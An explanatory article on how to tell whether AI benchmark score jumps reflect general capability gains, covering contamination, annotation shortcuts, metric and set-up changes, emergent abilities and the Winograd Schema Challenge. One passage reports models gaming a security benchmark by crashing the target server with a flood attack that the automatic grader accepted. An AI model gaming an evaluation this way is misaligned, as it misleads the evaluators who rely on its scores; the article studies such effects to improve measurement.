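# When Benchmark Breakthroughs Are Evidence of General Capability Gains

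## What can make a benchmark score jump?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, buyers and governments use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models, especially large language models, which are trained to predict text in very large datasets and can then answer questions, write software and use tools. When a new model scores far above its predecessors, the cause is often a gain in general capability, meaning ability across many different tasks, including ones the developer did not train for. But a score can also jump because the training data contained the test questions or because the testers changed their procedure, and such a jump is weak evidence of how the model will do on other tasks.

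### What a score measures

Benchmarking predates language models by decades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had struggled to tell whether the grand AI projects it funded were making progress. In the late 1980s the agency turned to concrete problems with public training data, and scored entrants on data they had not seen. A benchmark in this tradition has four parts: a problem, a standard dataset with separate training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a classic example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of images that a program gets right.

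The arithmetic is simple. Each item earns a mark, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is the average:

score = (mark on item 1 + mark on item 2 + … + mark on item n) / n

A model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly scores 80%. Graders usually check each answer against a reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching.

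This average approximates how the model would do on new items from the same population if three conditions hold. The items must be independent of the model, so that nobody has trained the model on them; they must be independent draws from that population; and there must be enough of them. Evaluators usually secure the first condition with a held-out test, keeping the questions away from the model and its developers until they test the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme based on this principle. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* presents the programme as a stricter alternative to conventional public benchmarks.

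Even a perfect held-out test covers only its own population of items. Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems used to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so the benchmark checks whether a model's short answers exactly match the correct ones. Answering correctly also takes reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic, so a model could gain points by calculating better with no change in its reasoning. The choice of items also limits what a score can show. When an exam forbids calculators, examiners pick numbers that are easy to work with, and a high mark does not predict performance on large numbers.

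Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka express it as a piece of logic, M ∧ A → I: the measurement M supports the inference I only together with some assumptions A, and those assumptions need evidence of their own. Benchmark papers often supply none. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own.)

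A benchmark score is only evidence of a capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers care whether a system can do the mathematics needed to price insurance or teach children, and not much about any particular set of problems. For programming, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes any single benchmark as at best a noisy and partial measurement of the general ability. Several benchmarks together measure it better, and some researchers use statistical methods to look for one general factor behind all the scores. Evaluators still use benchmarks because they are practical. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, while granting that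 they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

A score also loses its value as evidence when it has little room left to rise. The best programs now reach about 99.87% on MNIST. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. Their index measures how close the top five models' scores are to each other, relative to the estimated noise, so a few of the 29 may be benchmarks on which all the leading models are stuck at middling scores. Saturation isn't necessarily a defect, since models may have mastered the task, but once a benchmark is saturated, even a large gain in ability may produce no visible jump.

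### Six causes of a jump

Small jumps may be due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which models repair real faults in software projects. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. An improvement of two or three points, which many papers would report as progress, can therefore be noise.

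A larger jump calls for an explanation. Suppose that an older model scores 60% on a test of 500 multiple-choice mathematics problems and its successor scores 80%. Six things could have happened:

1. A broad gain in ability: the new model reasons better, and it has also improved at chemistry and contract law, which have nothing to do with the test.
2. Training aimed at the task type: the developer trained the new model on half a million problems of the same kind, none of them from the test.
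3. Shortcuts in the questions: the right option is usually the longest one, and the new model has learned to pick long options.
4. Leaked questions: a website published 200 of the problems with their answers, and the developer's training data included that website.
5. Cheating: the new model had web access during the test and looked up the answer key.
6. A changed metric or set-up: the old model had one attempt at each problem, while the new one had five attempts and a calculator.

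Training a model on the type of task a benchmark uses can raise its score, and this is easy to overlook because it breaks no rule. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After every model received the same additional training on relevant task data, the difference became small and statistically insignificant. The newer models' lead apparently came mostly from more practice at that type of task. Such practice teaches a real skill, but the skill may be narrow. These models are also old now, and practice may explain a quite different share of progress today.

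A shortcut, or annotation artifact, is a pattern in the questions that lets a model find the answer without the ability being tested. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more generally as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Without seeing the question, a model can pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It can also work out that the other three do not degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. Balepur and colleagues count only the first route as a shortcut, which is reasonable because the second takes much of the knowledge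 that the question was meant to test. By this standard, they found shortcuts in 21% of the items in one benchmark.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually clear case. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, solved a problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, then wrote out the next four problems in order, with the reference solutions and a typo from the original. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval. The evidence of contamination is usually weaker. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, on the web, which makes it likely, but not certain, that they are in training data.

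Cheating happens during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. In one security benchmark, models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but some crashed the target server with a crude flood attack instead, and the automatic grader accepted it. Such successes made up at least 4.8% of the logs for that benchmark, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for each type of cheating on two others. Rates that low would explain only a small part of a 20-point jump. But they are lower bounds from 2025, and Hamin and Edelman warn that more capable models may find new ways to cheat.

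A change in metric or set-up can move a score without any change to the model. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written problems. After they corrected the grading and dropped defective questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. These scores correspond to about 96 correct answers out of 202 and 91 out of 116, so nearly all of the rise comes from the smaller denominator. The physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so removing some of them was bound to raise the score. The new figure may well be closer to the truth, but anyone who compared it with an older model's uncorrected score would mistake the effect of the corrections for a capability gain.

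Routine maintenance has similar effects. In 2026, Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on tasks they carry out on a computer's command line, moved to a version that gives every task the same eight-hour limit, fixes 19 tasks and drops 8. Its versioning rules require new runs after such changes because old and new scores are no longer comparable.

### How much of the gain each cause explains

Several causes can be at work in the same jump, so the useful question is how much of the gain each one explains. A simple model from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, helps to frame it:

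score = true quality + systematic bias + noise

Leaks and benchmark-specific training belong to the bias term, as do shortcuts. Subtracting the old model's score from the new one's gives

change in score = change in true quality + change in bias + change in noise

A bias that shifts both models' scores by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them. Shortcuts in a test, or leaks of its contents, can therefore explain a jump only if they raise the new model's score more than they raised the old one's. An evaluator who wants to explain a jump needs to examine both models.

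*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tries to estimate how much leaked questions raise scores by marking as wrong every question that a model could reproduce. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base lose only 1.5 and 1.3 points. The method assumes that a model could have solved none of the leaked questions unaided, which is surely too harsh, so the detected leaks account for at most 16.6 points of ERNIE's score. Leaks that the method misses, such as reworded questions, would add to that.

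In the same study, benchmark-specific training and leaked tests probably both raised the scores of one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It solved 83.8% of a set of 89 programming tasks, but 68.0% of the same tasks after small modifications. On another benchmark, for 9 of 63 tasks, it stated requirements that existed only in the hidden tests, a sign that test material had reached its training data. The 83.8% score should not be dismissed entirely, because the model still solved two thirds of the modified tasks, and the modifications may have made some of them harder.

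### Updating the odds of a broad gain

An evaluator who cannot yet apportion the points can still estimate how probable it is that a broad gain has taken place, and revise the estimate as results come in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, is easiest to use in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result, if the gain is real) / P(result, if it is not)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from any study.

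Suppose that before seeing any score, the evaluator gives a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, that the new model in the example above is broadly more capable than the old one by a wide margin. The score then jumps from 60% to 80%. The evaluator judges that a jump of this size had a probability of 0.6 if the gain is real and 0.3 if it is not, because the other five causes also produce such jumps fairly often. A held-out test then confirms the improvement, a result that had a probability of 0.9 if the gain is real and 0.15 if it is not.

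| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of a broad gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| After the jump | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| After the held-out test | 0.9 / 0.15 = 6 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

After the jump alone, a broad gain is still less likely than not, at 33%. Most of the increase comes from the held-out test, which raises the probability to 75%. Had the test failed to confirm the gain, the probability would have fallen to about 6%, because such a failure has a probability of 0.1 if the gain is real and 0.85 if it is not. The 75% is the probability that the gain exists, not the share of the 20 points it accounts for. Some of those points may come from leaks even if the model has improved a great deal.

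An evaluator who started at 50% instead of 20% would end at 92% on the same evidence, and 20% may be too low for a new flagship model during a period of fast progress. How high the probability must be before anyone acts depends on the consequences of being wrong.

The evaluator has to estimate the second likelihood ratio given the first result. The 0.15 is the probability that the held-out test shows an improvement if there is no broad gain *and* the model has already jumped on the original test. Suppose the held-out questions are new but come from the same writers, who again tend to make the right option the longest. A model that jumped by picking long options will then very likely jump again. If the probability of a false confirmation is 0.6 instead of 0.15, the ratio drops from 6 to 1.5 and the final probability from 75% to 43%. If the held-out test reproduces the flaw completely, a confirming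 result is equally likely with or without a broad gain, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 33%.

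## Can the metric or the test set-up create a jump?

A held-out test usually uses the same scoring rule as the original, so a jump that the rule creates will appear there too. For example, when a model needs several steps to reach the answer, exact matching can turn small improvements in accuracy at each step into a large jump in the score.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, solves the task with probability p^20.

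| Accuracy per step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the score by 70 points. Each point of accuracy adds more to the score when accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 81% per step adds 0.3 points, while going from 98% to 99% adds 15. Someone who saw only the scores of successive models would see several failures and then a breakthrough, even if each model's accuracy per step had improved by a similar amount.

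In practice, a model's errors are correlated. A model that misreads a problem gets many steps wrong at once, and a model that works in stages can sometimes correct an earlier mistake. Both effects raise the share of solved tasks above p^20, so the real curve is probably less steep than the one in the table.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to an argument that began in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to the paper, nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, models score no better than chance up to a certain size, and then their scores climb steeply.

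A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that the suddenness came from the researchers' choice of metric. The paper keeps the models' outputs fixed and changes only how they are graded. On addition problems, for example, scores rise sharply with model size if only a completely correct sum counts. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, larger models produced steadily more accurate sequences of digits.

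*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives perhaps the clearest example. The researchers tested 19 models on multi-step problems in Korean. Scores stayed near zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10^25 operations, then rose sharply. The researchers also graded each step separately and fitted a regression to all but the top five models. It predicted the top five models' accuracy on every step except the last. In one group of problems, the last step was a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability for a large model. Errors accumulating over the steps better explain the jump, as in the table above.

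Other researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Besides accuracy, the study used two continuous measures: the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three measures began to improve markedly only after the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, had dropped below a threshold. This is good evidence against the claim that metrics explain every jump. It is weaker evidence that jumps are unpredictable, because loss falls quite smoothly as models grow. Once researchers know the threshold for an ability, they can estimate when a larger model will reach it,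 but they may learn the threshold only after some model has crossed it.

Chance in training may also contribute to jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to add numbers from different random starting points. The models' results fell into distinct clusters, even under a continuous metric. That metric was the largest loss on any single token (here, a piece of a number), which is still strict because one badly predicted token determines the score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, though these measures are very different from benchmark scores.

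*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still counts emergent abilities among the most interesting effects of scaling and notes that researchers continue to dispute whether they appear suddenly. The evidence supports the view that all-or-nothing grading produced many of the early jumps, but that some abrupt changes remain without it. An evaluator facing a new jump can at least repeat the easy test that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, which is to grade the same answers again with partial credit.

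A jump that vanishes under partial credit may still matter a great deal. Suppose the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724. Three of the four digits are right, but the answer is off by 7,000 and useless for accounting. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether an ability is a mirage depends partly on what counts as mastering the task, which the mathematical form of the metric cannot settle. If a 20-step job is usable only when every step is right, a model with 90% accuracy per step completes about one job in eight, while a model with 99% accuracy completes about four in five. That improvement may make the work worth delegating. The all-or-nothing score is the right measure of this change in usefulness, but it greatly exaggerates the change in per-step accuracy, which is the better measure to track for forecasting the next jump.

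### Chance and the size of the test

The fewer questions a test has, the more its scores depend on chance. For a score s on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. On a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the margin for the same score is about 14 points. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, measured 84.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Google had reported 86.4%, which is within one standard error of Epoch's result.

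The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is wider than on a single score, because both scores are uncertain. For a jump from 60% to 80%, it is about 9 points on a 198-question test and 23 points on a 30-question test, so even a 20-point jump on the shorter test could be luck. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows the margin, since both answered the same questions. Repeating the test also helps by averaging out variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions.

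Small subsets of a benchmark can produce large score gaps by chance. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, divided into Tiers 1–3 and a research-level Tier 4. OpenAI funded it and has access to 28 of Tier 4's original 48 private problems, while Epoch holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can access and 55% of those it can't. That 30-point gap was not statistically significant.

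### Tools, effort, time and attempts

Even a large test, run many times, measures a model only under particular conditions. These include the prompts, tools, time and effort settings that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. Even choices that look trivial can change the score. The Decoder, reporting on work by Epoch AI, compares four popular software libraries for running benchmarks, which use different prompts and allow different amounts of randomness in the answers. The same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold, the software that controls the model and gives it tools, moved scores by up to 11 points.

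Different testers can therefore publish very different scores for one model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported over 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, its early-2025 model, when the model could use Python, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computation per problem, or a different subset of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290).

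Epoch has also changed its procedure. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because they were increasingly running out, and it reran only some recent, strong models. Technical faults can also lower scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, but Epoch had marked 3 of the 48 problems as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing, so its score could have been up to 6 points higher. When GPT-5.2 Pro ran into timeouts, Epoch entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model scored 31%. If Epoch had counted the timeouts as failures, that record score would have been lower.

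Extra attempts also raise a score, though by less than they would if the attempts were independent. A model that solves each problem with probability p would solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs on Tier 4. The formula predicts 23% for the two runs combined, but the model solved only eight different problems (17%) because it mostly solved the same ones both times.

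Time limits had a large effect on scores in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets a fixed limit for each of its 89 tasks. A model that reasons at length or runs on a slow server may run out of time on a task it could have finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 82%, averaged over five attempts at each task. Anthropic then applied the benchmark's version 2.1 corrections, which address ambiguous instructions and tight resource limits, and extended the time limit to four hours, about four times the original. The score rose to 92.1%, cutting the failure rate by more than half. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained less from the same changes. OpenAI had used specialised software to obtain its own published score for GPT-5.4.

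| Conditions | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, both scores from Anthropic | 82% | 68.3% | 13.7 points |
| Original version, OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.4 | 82% | 75.1% | 6.9 points |
| Corrected tasks, four-hour limit | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 points |

Mythos Preview leads in every row, but its lead more than doubles between the second row and the third. Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limits together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed. Changed conditions can also exaggerate progress over time. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 65.4% under the original conditions, 16.6 points below Mythos Preview. Comparing that score with Mythos Preview's 92.1% under the new conditions would give a jump of 26.7 points, about 10 of which come from the changed conditions.

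Anthropic argues that strict time limits can hide real gains in capability behind differences in speed. That is fair if the question is what a model can do at all, but a buyer who needs fast answers has reason to keep the limits. Comparing models on a single version of a benchmark gets harder as versions multiply. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 among its legacy tests and uses version 4.0.

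### The correction of FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the count rose to 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, dated 12 June, records 123 corrected problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. Epoch also removed 5 problems from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, which left 338.

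When the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the old Tier 4 at 40%, so a perfect mathematician would have scored about 60%. Epoch rescales the old results to allow for this in its index of general capability. *AI Co-Mathematician* reports that a Google DeepMind system scored 48% on the old Tier 4, a record at the time and about 80% of the attainable score.

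All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 on the old Tier 4, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts it at about 75% on the new one. The correction could explain most of this increase, but not all of it. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems and the new one to roughly 31 of 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 repaired problems and none of the 17 it had already solved had been removed, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%. The rest of the increase must come from a different set-up or a lucky run.

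Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the corrected Tier 4 with 88%, 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the same problems. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Pro, which had scored 38% a few months earlier, is 50 points, but that earlier score came from the old version of the test. The errors had also made earlier progress look smaller than it was. Two models that solve 50% and 90% of the sound problems would have scored about 30% and 54% on the old Tier 4, a gap of 24 points instead of 40. Such faults may well be common in other benchmarks, and in October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, a programme to audit the quality of AI benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

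## How do evaluators find shortcuts in test questions?

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still contain shortcuts. They are hard to spot by reading, because a person judges one question at a time, while a model in training picks up regularities across thousands. Evaluators therefore run experiments in which they hide the information a question should depend on and see whether models can still answer, or change the question so that the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2018 and 2021 on models far weaker than today's, and evaluators still use them.

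### Hiding part of the question

Much of the early work concerned natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. It implies the hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock, and contradicts the hypothesis that the woman is not taking money for her sticks.

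In natural language inference, a label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so nobody should be able to predict it from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model that read both sentences (80.6%). It did no better than the most common label on the other four, so the problem depends heavily on how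 people build a dataset.

Counting words shows where such a classifier gets its information. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word and label,

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word has a value of about one third for each. A word with a value near 1 gives the label away. Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

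PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

In SNLI, "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were signs of contradiction. Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and many of the photos showed dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" were signs that a hypothesis followed from its premise, probably in part because the instructions paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with a matching hypothesis that mentioned animals outdoors. Length was another clue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long. No single word explains much of the 67%, because even the five words most typical of contradiction each appeared in at most 3.2% of the contradictions.

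Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on shortcuts. That is plausible, but a model that used only the classifier's clues would have failed nearly all the hard items, so the best model must have used other information too. Some of the easy items may also be easy for legitimate reasons, such as the model having learned that a dog is an animal.

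### Questions on which the shortcut fails

A challenge set consists of questions for which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assume a premise implies any sentence made of its words. This rule gives the right answer when the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" is paired with "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, 2,158 training examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it.

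Their challenge set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers this rule and two narrower versions. Under one, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced." Under the other, a premise implies any complete clause it contains, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept." The rules give the right answer for only half of the pairs.

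Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right when the rules gave the correct answer, but they mostly scored below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one, although guessing would have scored 50%. A model that found the sentences too hard would have got about half of them right, so these models must have been applying the rules or something very similar. Even BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% when the only change was to swap subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the failures, which suggests that they came at least partly from the original training data.

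Contrast sets can expose a shortcut without evaluators first guessing what it is, as they must to build a challenge set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit existing test questions slightly so that the correct answer changed. One question asks whether two chow dogs are face to face in a picture. Changing "dogs" to "cats" changes the answer from true to false. A model that follows a clue in the unchanged words will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong.

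The experts edited questions from ten datasets, and about a week of one person's work produced about 1,000 edited questions. They did not look at any model's answers while editing, because that could have tailored the questions to one model's weaknesses. Models near the state of the art scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, which is how often a model answered an original question and all its edited versions correctly. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was 39%.

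To check whether the edited questions were simply harder, members of the team answered questions that other members had edited, taken from four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The largest drop was on Quoref, which tests the ability to track who or what a text refers to. The model had lost 15.1 points on Quoref, so extra difficulty could explain almost half of that loss, but much less of the losses on the other three datasets.

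### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The idea of a small edit that reverses the answer is older than contrast sets. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He called his test the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences such as these:

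- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The task is to decide what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the sentence with "large" and the suitcase in the sentence with "small". People see this at once because they know how objects fit into containers. Levesque hoped that a machine would need the same kind of common sense, and he ruled out pairs that it could solve by simpler means. For instance, a schema about a racecar and a school bus must not depend on the word "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

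The challenge uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. A rule such as "choose the noun nearest to the pronoun" is right for exactly one sentence of the pair, so on average it scores 50%, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%. Good pairs were hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour. Researchers usually report scores on a collection of only 273 sentences.

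Some colleagues had doubts from the start. In a February 2011 email, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques without any understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with enough resources could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

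For years the challenge seemed hard to beat. At the only contest, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 similar pronoun problems taken from existing texts, and the best scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the Winograd sentences themselves, 57.1%, to 2018. Scores then rose to 72.5% in May 2019, with Kocijan's system, and to 90.1% that November, with another. Both systems used language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems. For the 90.1% system, these problems came from WinoGrande, a much larger collection in the same style.

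### Re-examining the Winograd scores

Researchers were already looking for shortcuts before scores reached 90%. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) found in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs but rarely about repairing trees. The largest model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 91.9% on these 37 sentences and 65.7% on the rest. There are too few such sentences to explain the later scores, because a program that solved all 37 and guessed on the other 236 would score only about 57%.

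Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates wherever the sentence still made sense. If "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie" becomes "Janie did not pass the ball to Emma", the answer should switch too. On the 131 sentences that allowed a swap, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%. The accuracy of a combination of 14 other language models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%, close to chance.

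Overlap with training text was another possible explanation. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the models' training data for sentences similar to those in the test. BERT scored 79.2% on test sentences with a match and 69.5% on those without. RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 91.7% and 85.7%, but the second figure is based on only 21 sentences, 18 of which it got right, so the six-point difference is weak evidence that overlap mattered.

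Close matches seemed to help more than exact copies. A copy of "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" leaves the pronoun ambiguous, but a sentence about someone who couldn't lift Melissa because *she* was so heavy shows which reading is right. Learning from the Melissa sentence is much closer to acquiring common knowledge than to memorising an answer. Emami and colleagues add that the matched sentences may have been easier for some unrelated reason, and that models stayed well above chance on the unmatched ones.

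In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) objected to the scoring and gave a point only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly. Random guessing then earns 25% instead of 50%, because the chance of getting both sentences right is 1/2 × 1/2. A model that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences gives the same answer to both, so it earns 50% when sentences are scored separately and 0% when they are scored in pairs.

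They applied this scoring to a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. They also ran two partial-input tests. One kept only the half of the sentence with the pronoun ("because it is too large"), and the other deleted the two candidates from the sentence but still offered them as options.

| What RoBERTa saw | Scored by sentences | Scored by pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Full sentences, word-association items removed | 89.5% | 79.1% |
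| Half of the sentence | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Sentence without the candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 25% |

The drop from 89.7% to 79.4% looks like the discovery of new failures, but it isn't. The percentages correspond to 28 wrong sentences out of 272 and 28 failed pairs out of 136, so every error fell in a different pair. In each failed pair, RoBERTa chose the same noun both times and was bound to be right once. If a model solves a share u of the pairs and gives the same answer twice in all the others, its score by sentences is

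u + (1 − u) / 2

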